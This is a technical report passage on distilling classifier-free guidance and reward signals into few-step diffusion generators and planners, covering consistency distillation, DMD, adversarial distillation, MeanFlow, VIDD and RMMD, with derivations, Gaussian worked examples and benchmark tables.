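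Only some later open models use guidance distillation. Black Forest Labs again lists it among the features of FLUX.2-dev, released in November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025, kept ordinary CFG. The example code on its model card supplies a negative prompt and a scale of 4, and the sampler runs both branches.

The software does little to show this distinction. In Diffusers, a widely used library for running diffusion models, the "guidance_scale" setting multiplies the difference between two predictions when the model is Stable Diffusion. With FLUX.1-dev, the setting of the same name is a number that the network takes as input. Qwen-Image's setting is called "true_cfg_scale" instead, a name that partly indicates the distinction.

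The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Scale still an input? | Unconditional branch still trained? | Original model recoverable by removing a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guidance distillation (Meng and colleagues, stage one) | Yes, reliable only within the training range | No | No |
| External guide network (Hsiao and colleagues) | Yes, but too weak at low settings | No further training, but intact in the frozen base | Yes |
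| Adapters (Jensen and Sadat) | Yes | No further training, but intact in the frozen base | Yes |
| Guidance-free training (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, as β = 1/w | Yes, on 10% of examples | No, but β = 1 gives an ordinary conditional prediction |
| Invertible guided consistency training (Hsu and colleagues) | Yes, with a different meaning from CFG | No | No, there is no original model |
| FLUX.1-dev | Yes, range unpublished | Not documented | No |

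## Few-step distillation and the guidance scale it fixes

Guidance distillation removes the second pass, but a sampler with 50 steps still runs the network 50 times. Few-step distillation cuts this to between one and eight runs. Developers of text-to-image models usually distill from a guided teacher, because the unguided teacher's images are poor. The student learns to sample in fewer steps and to reproduce the guidance at the same time, and the training method determines whether users can still change the guidance scale.

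The second stage of Meng and colleagues' procedure, progressive distillation, was an early example of few-step distillation. A student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then becomes the teacher for the next round, so the number of steps halves each time. The guidance scale w stays an input throughout. However, each halving needs more training, and errors can build up from round to round. Most later methods train the few-step student in a single round.

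### Consistency distillation

When a deterministic sampler takes very small steps, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole path from noise to image. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, introduced the consistency models mentioned in the previous section, which jump from any point on such a path straight to its end. If t is the standard deviation of the added noise and the data are not shrunk, the path follows the differential equation

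dx/dt = −t · s(x, t),

where s is the score. Write f(x_t, t) for the network's answer. It must be the same for every point on one path, and it must equal the input when that input is already the endpoint. The second condition rules out a useless solution, in which the network gives the same output for everything. Song and colleagues build it into the network by writing

f(x, t) = c_skip(t) · x + c_out(t) · F(x, t),

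where F is an ordinary neural network, and c_skip is 1 and c_out is 0 at the end of the path.

Each training iteration compares two neighbouring points:

1. Add noise to a training image to get x at noise level t_{n+1}.
2. Let the teacher take one solver step, which gives a slightly cleaner point x̂ at level t_n.
3. Run the student on x, and run a slowly updated copy of the student on x̂.
4. Adjust the student to bring its answer closer to the copy's answer.

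The loss is E[d(f(x, t_{n+1}), f_copy(x̂, t_n))], where d measures the distance between two images. The teacher never has to generate a complete image. Near the end of the path, the correct output is almost identical to the input, and training extends accurate predictions from there to higher noise levels by matching each level's output to that of the next lower level.

Without guidance, Song and colleagues' student reached an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 in one step and 2.93 in two. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 6.20 in one step and 4.70 in two. To use more than one step, the sampler jumps to the endpoint, adds some noise back, and jumps again. The 2026 survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* still gives essentially the same loss as Song and colleagues.

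### Latent consistency models

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Consistency Models*, applied this method to Stable Diffusion, which generates a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decodes it at the end. They put the guidance into the teacher's solver step. Let Ψ_c be the displacement that one solver step produces with the prompt, and Ψ_u the displacement without it. In this report's notation, the cleaner neighbour of a latent z is

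ẑ = z + Ψ_u + w(Ψ_c − Ψ_u).

With DDIM as the solver, this is exactly one DDIM step with the guided prediction, because a DDIM step is linear in the predicted noise. The rest of the training stays the same. The neighbouring points now lie on a guided path, so the student learns to predict where guided paths end.

Luo and colleagues draw w at random from 3 to 15 in each iteration (they write 2 to 14, because their formula uses 1 + w) and give it to the student as an input. The student is therefore scale-conditioned, like the one-pass students of the previous section, and the same warning about scales outside the training range applies. Stable Diffusion's schedule has 1,000 noise levels, and adjacent levels are so similar that comparing them gives a tiny loss and slow training. Luo and colleagues fixed this by lengthening the teacher's steps, so that the points compared are 20 levels apart.

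At w = 9 and 512 × 512 pixels, they report these FID scores:

| Steps | DDIM with CFG | Meng and colleagues' method, retrained | Latent consistency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183.29 | 108.21 | 35.36 |
| 2 | 81.05 | 33.25 | 13.31 |
| 4 | 22.38 | 15.12 | 11.10 |
| 8 | 13.83 | 13.89 | 11.84 |

The middle column comes from Luo and colleagues' reproduction, which used a batch size of 72 instead of the original 512. They acknowledge that longer training with more computation would improve its results. But both methods had the same budget in this comparison, and the consistency model is clearly better at one and two steps.

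As users would expect, raising the scale input w increases the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, but eventually worsens FID. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same loss and scale input and adds a reward for the student's one-step images.

The number of jumps also affects the strength of the guidance. In the Gaussian example from the first section, with y = 1, w = 3 and a perfect student, one jump from pure noise gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, as the deterministic teacher does. If the sampler then adds noise of variance 1 and jumps again, the mean falls to 1.82 and the variance rises to 0.35. These values are closer to those of the stochastic sampler (1.75 and 0.39), because the added noise undoes part of the overshoot. Going from one jump to two without changing w therefore weakens the guidance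 slightly.

### Ordinary CFG on top of a guided student

Software for diffusion models often runs CFG by default, and a student of this kind already contains guidance. Running CFG on it applies guidance twice. For a student that outputs a local prediction, the effect is easy to derive. Let w₁ be the scale it has absorbed and w₂ the scale that the sampler applies. With the prompt, the student returns s_u + w₁(s_c − s_u). With an empty prompt, the teacher's two branches coincide, so a perfect student returns s_u. CFG then gives

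s_u + w₂[s_u + w₁(s_c − s_u) − s_u] = s_u + w₁w₂(s_c − s_u).

The scales multiply. A student set to 8, inside a sampler set to 7.5, would produce guidance of strength 60.

A latent consistency model outputs endpoints instead, and extrapolating between endpoints is worse. In the Gaussian example, let z be the starting noise, scaled to variance 1. With the prompt and w₁ = 3, a perfect student jumps to 2 + 0.5z. With an empty prompt, it jumps to 1.41z. CFG at w₂ = 3 combines these into

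1.41z + 3(2 + 0.5z − 1.41z) = 6 − 1.33z.

The mean is now 6. The teacher, sampled deterministically at w = 9, has a mean of 2.37 because it recalculates the guidance term at every small step, and the term weakens as the sample approaches the point where the two scores agree. A single extrapolation between endpoints is not corrected in this way.

The training algorithm of Luo and colleagues never replaces the caption with an empty one, so the student is never trained on the unconditional branch. This makes negative prompts unreliable too. *Phased Consistency Models* (2024) used a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts and negative prompts, then generated ten images for each pair. A student trained without CFG in the solver step responded much more to the negative prompts than a latent consistency model did.

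### Distribution matching distillation

Consistency distillation ties each starting noise to one particular endpoint. Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, drops this requirement. The student may turn a given noise into a different image from the teacher's, provided that its images as a whole have the right distribution. Yin and colleagues introduced DMD for large text-to-image models in 2024. One iteration runs as follows:

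1. The student generates an image from noise and a prompt, in one or a few steps.
2. The procedure adds fresh noise to this image, at a random level τ.
3. The frozen teacher estimates the score at the noisy image. A second network, called the fake model, also estimates a score there. It trains continuously on the student's outputs, so it tracks the score of the student's own distribution.
4. The difference between the two scores is the direction in which the student's image should move, and backpropagation turns it into a change in the student's weights.

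The difference of scores comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's noised distribution p_fake and the teacher's p_real, which is E[log p_fake(x) − log p_real(x)] over the student's noisy images x. Changing the student's weights θ moves x and also changes the function log p_fake. The second effect averages to zero, because a density always integrates to 1. What remains is

E[(s_fake(x) − s_real(x)) · ∂x/∂θ].

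Moving against this gradient pushes the images along s_real − s_fake, toward regions where the teacher's distribution has more probability than the student's.

This derivation calls for the teacher's plain conditional score, s_real,c. In practice that gives poor images, so developers use the guided score instead and leave the fake model unguided. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, separates the consequences of this substitution. The direction that developers actually use is

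s_real,u + w(s_real,c − s_real,u) − s_fake,c.

Adding and subtracting s_real,c splits it into two parts:

(s_real,c − s_fake,c) + (w − 1)(s_real,c − s_real,u).

The first part is the original distribution matching. The second is the CFG term, which is multiplied by w − 1 and so disappears at w = 1. It is applied to the student's image as a training signal.

The teacher uses a single guidance scale w throughout training, and the student's only inputs are the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt. The student's guidance scale is therefore fixed, and a user who wants a different w has to train another student.

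The two parts of the formula cancel when s_fake,c equals the guided score, so training pushes the student toward a distribution that has the CFG score at every noise level. No distribution can satisfy this exactly. In the Gaussian example at w = 3, matching the guided score at zero noise requires clean samples with variance 0.5, while matching it at noise variance 1 requires clean samples with variance 0.2. The student's distribution is therefore a compromise that depends on how often training uses each noise level.

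### The evidence that CFG drives the conversion

*Decoupled DMD* claims that the CFG part turns a many-step model into a few-step one, while distribution matching mostly keeps the training stable. The main evidence is an ablation that compares training with both parts, with the CFG part alone, and with distribution matching alone. Two models of human preference, ImageReward and HPS v2.1, scored images for 1,000 prompts.

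With the CFG part alone, the student quickly learned to make good images in a few steps, and their content closely resembled that of the full method's images. But as training continued, colours became oversaturated, fine-grained noise appeared, and the student eventually collapsed. Distribution matching alone gave reasonable four-step images, but their quality was clearly lower. Training with both parts was stable and gave the best results.

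The formula predicts this collapse. The CFG part depends on the teacher's two scores and does not measure how far the student has drifted. In the Gaussian example, this part by itself pulls every output toward one point, whatever noise the student starts from. That point is 2 at zero noise and 3 at noise variance 1, whereas real data with y = 1 average 1.

A further experiment replaced distribution matching with other ways of stabilising a four-step student of Stable Diffusion XL. The simplest was a penalty that keeps the mean and variance of each image's values near those of real images. It prevented the collapse, but the images were noticeably worse than with distribution matching. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, also helped, but training still collapsed after 4,000 iterations. Distribution matching is evidently not the only way to stabilise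 the CFG part.

The claim that distribution matching cannot do the conversion is less certain. On its own, it copies the unguided teacher, whose images are poor even with many steps. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would still score lower than a guided one, especially on preference models. The ablation doesn't compare the student with the unguided teacher at 50 steps, which would help show whether the conversion failed or the student faithfully copied a poor teacher. *Decoupled DMD* concedes that distribution matching can do the conversion in some cases, citing its success on small images.

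Another experiment trained a one-step student with the CFG part alone and restricted the noise levels at which it was computed. At very high noise, the CFG part improved the composition and broad areas of colour. Lower noise levels added edges and textures. Training collapsed when only low noise levels were used, presumably because detail is useless before the image has a composition.

In the second experiment, a fake model tracked a student trained on the CFG part, without influencing the student's training. When the student's images developed a checkerboard pattern, the pattern also appeared in the fake model's predictions but not in the teacher's. If the training had included the difference s_real,c − s_fake,c, this term would therefore have subtracted the checkerboard.

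These findings led to a new training schedule. The CFG part now uses only noise levels below that of the student's current step, where details remain unresolved, and distribution matching uses all levels. On the model Lumina-Image-2.0 with four steps, the results were:

| Training schedule | DPG-Bench | HPS v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 87.20 | 9.62 |
| Ordinary DMD | 83.90 | 10.34 |
| Both parts restricted | 85.64 | 11.08 |
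| Only the CFG part restricted | 85.85 | 11.59 |

DPG-Bench measures how well images follow long prompts, and HPS v3 predicts human preference. The students scored higher than their teacher on HPS v3 but lower on DPG-Bench. This could mean that preference models give higher scores to the crisp, vivid look that strong guidance produces, which would bias them as a measure of what the CFG part contributes. However, people also preferred the new schedule to the others, ranking it first 59.8% of the time in a three-way comparison of images for 500 prompts.

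*Decoupled DMD* does not establish why the CFG part converts a model into a few-step generator so well. It suggests that a model needs many steps because the outcome of each early choice cannot be predicted, and that guidance makes these choices predictable enough to learn in one go. The paper calls this a strong assumption. Alibaba's Z-Image project has adopted the method for an eight-step image generator.

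### A guidance scale that changes during training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-Flow*, keep the two parts but drop the constant scale. Let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. They set

w(t) = 1 + (w_max − 1) / (1 + γ · SNR(t)), with SNR(t) = t²/(1 − t)².

With their settings, w_max = 4 and γ = 1, the scale starts at 4 and falls to 2.5 at t = 0.5, to 1.3 at t = 0.75, and to 1 at the end. The student gets strong guidance while the composition forms and hardly any while textures are refined, when constant guidance tends to oversharpen. At w = 1 the prediction is the ordinary conditional one, although Wang and colleagues describe the schedule's end as a return to the "unconditional natural manifold".

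They also choose the noise level of the CFG part separately for each image. It lies ahead of the student's position t by κ/‖v_c − v_u‖, where v_c and v_u are the teacher's velocity predictions with and without the prompt, and κ is a constant. The more the prompt changes the prediction, the closer this noise level is to t.

Wang and colleagues present both rules as theorems about information. The rule for the scale, however, rests on the premise that guidance should be proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the image, so it is better seen as a reasonable heuristic. Their ablation tests it on Qwen-Image with two steps:

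| Schedule for w | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.85 | 88.37 |
| Linear decay | 0.85 | 87.82 |
| Cosine decay | 0.86 | 88.16 |
| The formula above | 0.86 | 88.67 |

GenEval checks whether the right objects appear with the right counts, colours and positions. Two of the three decaying schedules scored below the constant one on DPG-Bench, so lowering the scale over time does not always improve results. The differences between schedules are also small. The teacher scored 0.87 on GenEval and 88.32 on DPG-Bench with 100 network evaluations. There is stronger evidence that a student using two evaluations can come close to its teacher on tests of prompt-following.

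The student still has no scale input. No single number now describes the guidance it absorbed, because the strength depends on the step and the noise levels depend on the image. FLUX.1-dev, one of the three teachers, already contains distilled guidance, so unless its own guidance input is set to 1, the CFG part adds guidance to a prediction that is already guided.

### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation trains the student against a discriminator. In Sauer and colleagues' 2024 latent version, the teacher first generates training images with CFG at one constant scale. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from the student's, and the student learns to make its images indistinguishable from the teacher's. Because all the teacher's images share the same guidance strength, the student cannot learn what images at another strength would look like.

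Two well-known open models come from this family. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1-schnell with latent adversarial distillation, and Stability AI describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo as adversarially distilled. Both need about four steps. The example code on both model cards sets "guidance_scale" to 0, which does not remove the guidance these models absorbed. In the Diffusers library, this value makes Stable Diffusion skip the second pass and has no effect on FLUX.1-schnell, which has no guidance input. It is not the same as setting w = 0 in this report's formula, which would make the model ignore the prompt.

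### Distilling at w = 1 and guiding afterwards

The alternative is to leave guidance out of the distillation. In *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that Stable Diffusion's sampling paths become more complicated as the guidance scale rises, which makes them harder to imitate. They trained the student on the teacher's paths at w = 1 and applied ordinary CFG to the student after training. This training takes less compute because the teacher runs only its conditional branch, and the user can still choose the scale afterwards.

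They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at w = 7.5:

| Steps | FID, distilled at w = 1 | CLIP score | FID, guided progressive distillation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9 | 0.24 | 37.3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 0.28 | 26.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 23.5 | 0.29 | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 26.9 | 0.30 |

The student that Zhou and colleagues guided after distillation has a better FID at four steps but follows the prompt less closely at both step counts the two methods share. Each step also takes twice as much compute, because CFG still needs two passes. Zhou and colleagues say users can sample at any scale, but these figures cover only one scale.

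Long steps cause a problem of their own. CFG combines the two branches once per step, so with few steps the guidance gets few chances to correct itself. The Gaussian example shows how much this matters. Suppose the student makes perfect jumps along both unguided paths, and the sampler combines them at w = 3 for y = 1:

| Number of jumps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 (through noise level 1) | 2.34 | 0.14 |
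| 4 (through levels 2, 1 and 0.5) | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| Infinitely many | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Applying guidance after distillation therefore works tolerably with four steps but badly with one, where the overshoot is large and the samples lose almost all their variety. A developer who wants normal-looking results from guided one-step generation has a good reason to include the guidance in training.

### MeanFlow and other flow maps

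A flow map can jump between any two times on the path. Lai and colleagues treat consistency models, which always jump to the end, as a special case. *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants* (2024) likewise derives the consistency distillation loss as a special case of a more general loss for flow maps.

Geng, Deng and colleagues introduced MeanFlow in 2025 as a way to learn a flow map without a teacher. The network learns the average velocity between two times, and multiplying it by the time difference gives the jump between them. To include guidance, they replace the velocity in the training target with a guided velocity, computed with CFG at a chosen scale. The network then produces guided images in one evaluation, but only at that scale.

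Its successor, Improved Mean Flows (also 2025), lists the fixed scale as one of the original's two main weaknesses. It makes the guidance scale an input to the model, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022, so users can choose it when sampling. One-step models therefore don't need a fixed scale.

### Local predictions and jumps

Few-step students often keep the teacher's architecture, and their output may even be labeled "noise prediction", but it no longer means the same thing. The teacher predicts the direction of the path at one point, while the student predicts where the path ends, possibly after many changes of direction.

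In the Gaussian example, at pure noise with y = 1 and w = 3, the teacher's guided prediction of the clean sample is 3 for every starting noise, because it combines two averages, 1 with the condition and 0 without it. A consistency student at the same point returns 2 + 0.5z, which varies with the noise. Subtracting the teacher's prediction from the student's and calling the result a guidance term would confuse guidance with the effect of the jump.

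| Method | Guidance scale at inference | What one network evaluation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance distillation without fewer steps | Input | Local guided prediction |
| Progressive distillation (Meng and colleagues) | Input | Direction of a long guided step |
| Latent consistency model | Input | Endpoint of a guided path |
| DMD and *Decoupled DMD* | Fixed | An image, tied to the teacher's only as a distribution |
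| *IB-Flow* | Fixed, as a schedule | An image, tied to the teacher's only as a distribution |
| Adversarial distillation | Fixed | An image, tied to the teacher's only as a distribution |
| Distillation at w = 1 (Zhou and colleagues) | Free, at two passes per step | Direction of a long unguided step |
| MeanFlow | Fixed | Average velocity along a guided path |
| Improved Mean Flows | Input | Average velocity along a guided path |

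Some of these jumps still contain the local direction. When the two times given to MeanFlow coincide, the average velocity is simply the guided velocity at that point, so the network supplies a local prediction directly. For a consistency model, it takes calculus. The endpoint f(x_t, t) does not change along a path, so its total derivative is zero:

∂f/∂t + (∂f/∂x) · v = 0,

where v is the velocity of the path. If the matrix ∂f/∂x is invertible, this determines v. For a large image model the matrix is enormous, and small errors in the student could ruin the inversion, so the equation is more useful as a statement about what the student encodes than as a practical procedure.

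Students trained with DMD or adversarial distillation don't follow any particular path of the teacher's, so they have no such equation. In DMD, the fake model does provide a local score during training. If training has converged, s_fake,c is close to the guided score, and subtracting the teacher's s_real,c from it leaves roughly (w − 1)(s_real,c − s_real,u), the guidance term that the student absorbed. But developers usually release the student without the fake model.

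## Folding a reward into a generator or planner

In classifier-free guidance, the guidance term comes from the teacher's own two branches. A reward comes from a separate model or program that scores finished samples, and a developer can use it to steer sampling or to train. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that both uses can target the same tilted distribution. They fine-tune toward this distribution, which reward guidance approximates during sampling, and they treat classifier guidance as part of the same family of methods. In guidance, the reward model runs during sampling, so whoever runs the sampler can replace it. Training uses the reward model beforehand, and the finished model works without it.

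### A reward added to the consistency loss

Latent consistency distillation is a convenient place to add a reward. During training the student already predicts a finished image in one jump, so a reward model can score that prediction immediately, and the gradient doesn't have to pass through a long chain of denoising steps. Li and colleagues used this in 2024. Write f(z_t, w, c, t) for the student's predicted latent, D for the decoder that turns it into an image, and R for the reward model. Their loss is

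L = L_consistency − λ · E[R(D(f(z_t, w, c, t)), c)],

where λ is a constant that the developer chooses before training (they call it β). Each update makes the student's outputs at neighbouring noise levels more alike and also raises the reward of the decoded image.

After training, a user can still change the guidance scale w, but not λ. As in other latent consistency models, w is an input that varies during training, here between 6 and 16. λ appears only in the loss and stays fixed, so the network is never trained on other values. The reward affects the images at every w in the range, so if a user finds them too glossy, lowering w weakens only the CFG part and leaves the reward's influence in the weights.

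The reward improved the images. When the teacher was Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the reward was CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, paid raters generally preferred the student's two-step images to the teacher's 50-step ones. On one set of 3,200 prompts, they preferred the student's four-step images to the teacher's in 59.4% of comparisons, and to an ordinary latent consistency model's in 81.7%.

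It is tempting to read λ as the 1/α of the tilted distribution, but the two don't correspond. The consistency loss compares each output only with the output at a slightly lower noise level. The reward can therefore shift the output a little at every level, and the shifts add up. The Gaussian example from the first section shows how far this can go. Take y = 1 and w = 1, so that the sampling paths end in a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and let the reward be −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. If the loss uses squared distance and the network has unlimited capacity, the best output at each level is

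(output at the level below + 3λ) / (1 + λ).

Li and colleagues compare points 20 levels apart on a schedule of 1,000, which makes 50 links between the clean image and pure noise. For λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Links from the clean end | Mean | Variance | Variance of the tilted distribution with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 0.00007 | 0.009 |

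After 50 links, almost every sample lies at the reward's maximum, although the reward had only a tenth of the weight of the consistency term. The samples are also less varied than those of a tilted distribution with the same mean. Real training (here, 10,000 updates at a small learning rate) probably stops long before this optimum, so how strongly the reward affects the finished model depends on the length of training as well as on λ.

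### Over-optimised image rewards

A reward model learns its scores from a limited set of images, and a student trained against it can learn to produce images that score well without being good. Li and colleagues saw this with several reward models. The table gives scores from HPS v2.1, a model of human preference, averaged over four kinds of prompt, and FID on COCO captions. All students use four steps.

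| Model | HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 25.1 | 12.66 |
| Student without a reward | 20.2 | 19.05 |
| Student, CLIPScore | 27.5 | 19.22 |
| Student, PickScore | 29.1 | 22.02 |
| Student, ImageReward | 31.7 | 42.69 |
| Student, HPS v2.1 | 34.0 | 25.11 |
| Student, ImageReward through a proxy | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| Student, HPS v2.1 through a proxy | 28.2 | 17.52 |

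Training on ImageReward covered the pictures with fine-grained noise and more than doubled the FID, but HPS v2.1 still scored them well above the teacher's. Li and colleagues suspect that HPS v2.1 doesn't detect the noise because it shrinks each image before scoring it. HPS v2.1 also overrated the student trained on it, giving that student the highest score even though human raters liked it less than the CLIPScore student. The raters preferred the HPS v2.1 student to the teacher in 57.1% of comparisons and to the ordinary latent consistency model in 69.0%.

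A much larger λ produced a different fault for each reward. HPS v2.1 led to repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIPScore to words from the prompt written into the pictures. None of the three produced the fine-grained noise, although they shrink images in the same way as ImageReward. Shrinking may explain why a reward model fails to penalise the noise, but not why ImageReward's gradient creates it.

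The remedy was a second reward model, called a proxy, that scores latents without decoding them. In each iteration, the proxy and the original reward model rank the same three latents, which come from the real image, the student, and the slowly updated copy of the student. Training moves the proxy's rankings toward the original model's, while the student learns only from the proxy. Using the proxy removed the noise and brought the FID below that of the student trained without a reward. The method also works with a reward that has no gradient, because the original model supplies only comparisons. However, students trained with the proxy score lower on HPS v2.1, so part of the improvement may come from optimising the reward less strongly.

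### Distilling the guided step itself

*Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents VIDD, a method that distils reward guidance itself, whereas the consistency method adds a reward to a loss that has another purpose. VIDD designs proteins, DNA and small molecules. Many of its rewards come from programs without a usable gradient, such as a simulation of how well a molecule docks onto a protein.

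The teacher is a formula for how an ideally guided sampler would take each step. If p(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the base model's distribution over the next, slightly less noisy sample, the guided step has the distribution

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α),

where v is the soft value function from the first section. Taking every step from p* produces the tilted distribution. Su and colleagues note that classifier guidance and several other test-time methods approximate this same p*.

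The student minimises the divergence KL(p* ‖ p_student), which equals E[log p* − log p_student] with the average taken over samples from p*. The first term doesn't depend on the student. For the second, one can draw samples from p instead of p* and weight each by the ratio of the two, which is exp((v_{t−1} − v_t)/α). The loss thus becomes an ordinary log-likelihood in which steps toward higher reward count more. Training runs as follows:

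1. Generate complete sampling runs, some with the original pretrained model for variety and some with a recent copy of the student.
2. From each intermediate sample x_t, draw a next sample x_{t−1} from the copy.
3. Estimate the soft value of each of the two samples by predicting the clean sample it leads to and computing that sample's reward.
4. Give the step from x_t to x_{t−1} the weight exp((v_{t−1} − v_t)/α).
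5. Adjust the student to make the step more probable, in proportion to its weight.
6. After every K updates, replace the copy with the current student.

With α = 1, a step that raises the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.8 has a weight of 1.35, and a step that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 has a weight of 0.74. With α = 0.1, the weights are 20 and 0.05, so the student learns almost entirely from steps that raise the reward. Calculating the weights requires the reward's value but not its gradient.

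Replacing the copy makes α hard to interpret. If the student fitted its target perfectly each time, the first round would produce p(x) · exp(r(x)/α). The second round would start from that distribution and produce p(x) · exp(2r(x)/α), and each later round would strengthen the reward further. In the DNA experiment, 2,000 updates with a replacement every five make about 400 rounds. Five updates can't fit a target perfectly, so the accumulated strength must be far below 400/α. The value of α alone doesn't determine that strength, whereas guidance at sampling time has a known scale.

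Su and colleagues compared VIDD with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and with best-of-N sampling, which generates N samples from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The median results include these:

| Measure (higher is better) | Pretrained | Best of N | DDPO | VIDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a protein folded into sheets | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Predicted binding to the protein PD-L1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
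| Predicted binding to the protein IFNAR2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Docking of a small molecule to PARP1 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 |

N is 128 in the binding tasks and 32 in the others. For docking, the best of 32 samples from the pretrained model beats VIDD, and the best of 32 from VIDD reaches 12.1. The reward model is therefore still useful after the generator has been trained on its reward, although generating 32 samples takes 32 times as much compute.

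For DNA, the reward is a model's prediction of how active a sequence will be in liver cells. VIDD reached a median reward of 8.28 and DDPO 7.38. A classifier not used in training predicted that 82% of VIDD's sequences would be accessible in such cells but only 9% of DDPO's, a difference that can't be seen from the reward alone.

Diversity fell sharply on the two binding tasks, from 0.90 for the pretrained model to 0.55 and 0.52. Su and colleagues expected their divergence to help preserve diversity, because it penalises the student for missing outputs that the guided steps would produce, while DDPO implicitly minimises the reverse divergence. But DDPO's diversity was about the same on PD-L1 (0.53) and higher on IFNAR2 (0.72), although it achieved much less reward on IFNAR2.

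VIDD doesn't reduce the number of sampling steps. The DNA model still takes 128 and the molecule model 1,000, so any saving comes from not evaluating the reward while sampling.

### Separating distillation from reward training

Developers who want both a reward and fewer steps can train for the two together or one after the other. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) argue for training one after the other. Their objection to joint training is that the reward moves the student's images away from the teacher's training data. In a method like DMD, the teacher corrects the student's own noised images, and its corrections are reliable only for images that resemble that data, so they get worse as training continues.

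Jacq and colleagues extend this criticism to the reward-guided consistency method, but it fits that method less well because the teacher starts its solver steps from noised training images, which don't change as the student drifts. The shifts that accumulate from one noise level to the next seem a more likely cause of trouble.

Rewarded moment matching distillation (RMMD) has two phases, and the first uses no reward. An eight-step student predicts a clean image from a noisy one, and the training procedure adds noise to that prediction at a lower level than before. The teacher and an auxiliary network then each estimate the average clean image that could have produced this new noisy image. The auxiliary network tracks the student's outputs, like the fake model in DMD, and training reduces the difference between the two estimates. At the end of this phase, the developer freezes a copy of the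 networks as a reference.

In the second phase, each iteration does the following:

1. The student generates an image in eight steps, without storing gradients.
2. The procedure adds noise to this image at a random level.
3. The student predicts the clean image from it in one evaluation, and the reward model scores the prediction.
4. The update raises λ times the reward. Two penalties limit the change: the moment-matching loss, now measured against the frozen reference, and the squared distance from the frozen student's prediction.

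The gradient passes through only one evaluation, which saves memory. The noisy inputs are made from the student's own current images, so they resemble the inputs it receives in use. However, this method needs a differentiable reward.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the student had an FID of 1.26 before reward training, compared with 1.19 for its teacher. To measure how much image quality the student loses for each amount of reward, Jacq and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each value of λ. Ho and Salimans could plot the corresponding curve for the guidance scale w with a single trained network.

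RMMD achieved better trade-offs between reward and FID than three competitors. The comparison with DI++, which adds a reward to a loss much like DMD's, is the most relevant to the argument about joint training. But the DI++ student generated images in one step and the RMMD student in eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate phases.

Separating the two phases also makes it easier to change the reward or λ. The first phase uses no reward, so a developer can keep the frozen student and repeat only the second phase. On ImageNet, the second phase took 10,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for the first.

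Jacq and colleagues also applied RMMD to GenCast, a diffusion model that forecasts the weather 12 hours ahead and needs 59 network evaluations to do so. The reward was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a set of forecasts with the weather that actually followed. The student needs eight evaluations and runs about 7.5 times faster:

| Eight-step student | Average improvement in CRPS over the teacher | Variables and forecast times on which it beats the teacher |
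|---|---|---|
| Distilled without a reward | 0.82% | 75.0% |
| With the reward, inputs from recorded weather | 1.11% | 89.2% |
| With the reward, inputs from its own forecasts | 1.51% | 93.0% |

More than half of the improvement was present before training with the reward. The reward is also the test measure, so some improvement was expected. However, the reward applied only to the 12-hour forecast, and the student's advantage over the teacher grew for later forecasts, which the model makes by repeatedly feeding its output back in. Jacq and colleagues take this as a sign that the student models the weather better and hasn't merely learned to exploit the score. That seems reasonable, since faults the score missed in the 12-hour forecast would probably make later forecasts worse.

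### A planner with the reward in its weights

Janner and colleagues' Diffuser needs its return model at every denoising step. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation*, trained a planner that needs one network evaluation and no return model. Their method, RACTD, uses three networks:

- **The teacher** is a diffusion model that learns from recorded behaviour to generate the next 16 actions from the current state. It learns which actions are plausible, good and bad alike, without any reward.
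- **The return model** learns to predict the total future reward from a state and an action. It trains on clean data, because it will only score finished actions. Diffuser's return model has to judge noisy plans, which is harder.
- **The student** learns to generate the teacher's action sequences in one jump, while the frozen return model scores the result.

The student's loss has three parts, written here with λ for the reward weight:

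L = L_jump + L_data − λ · R(s, a).

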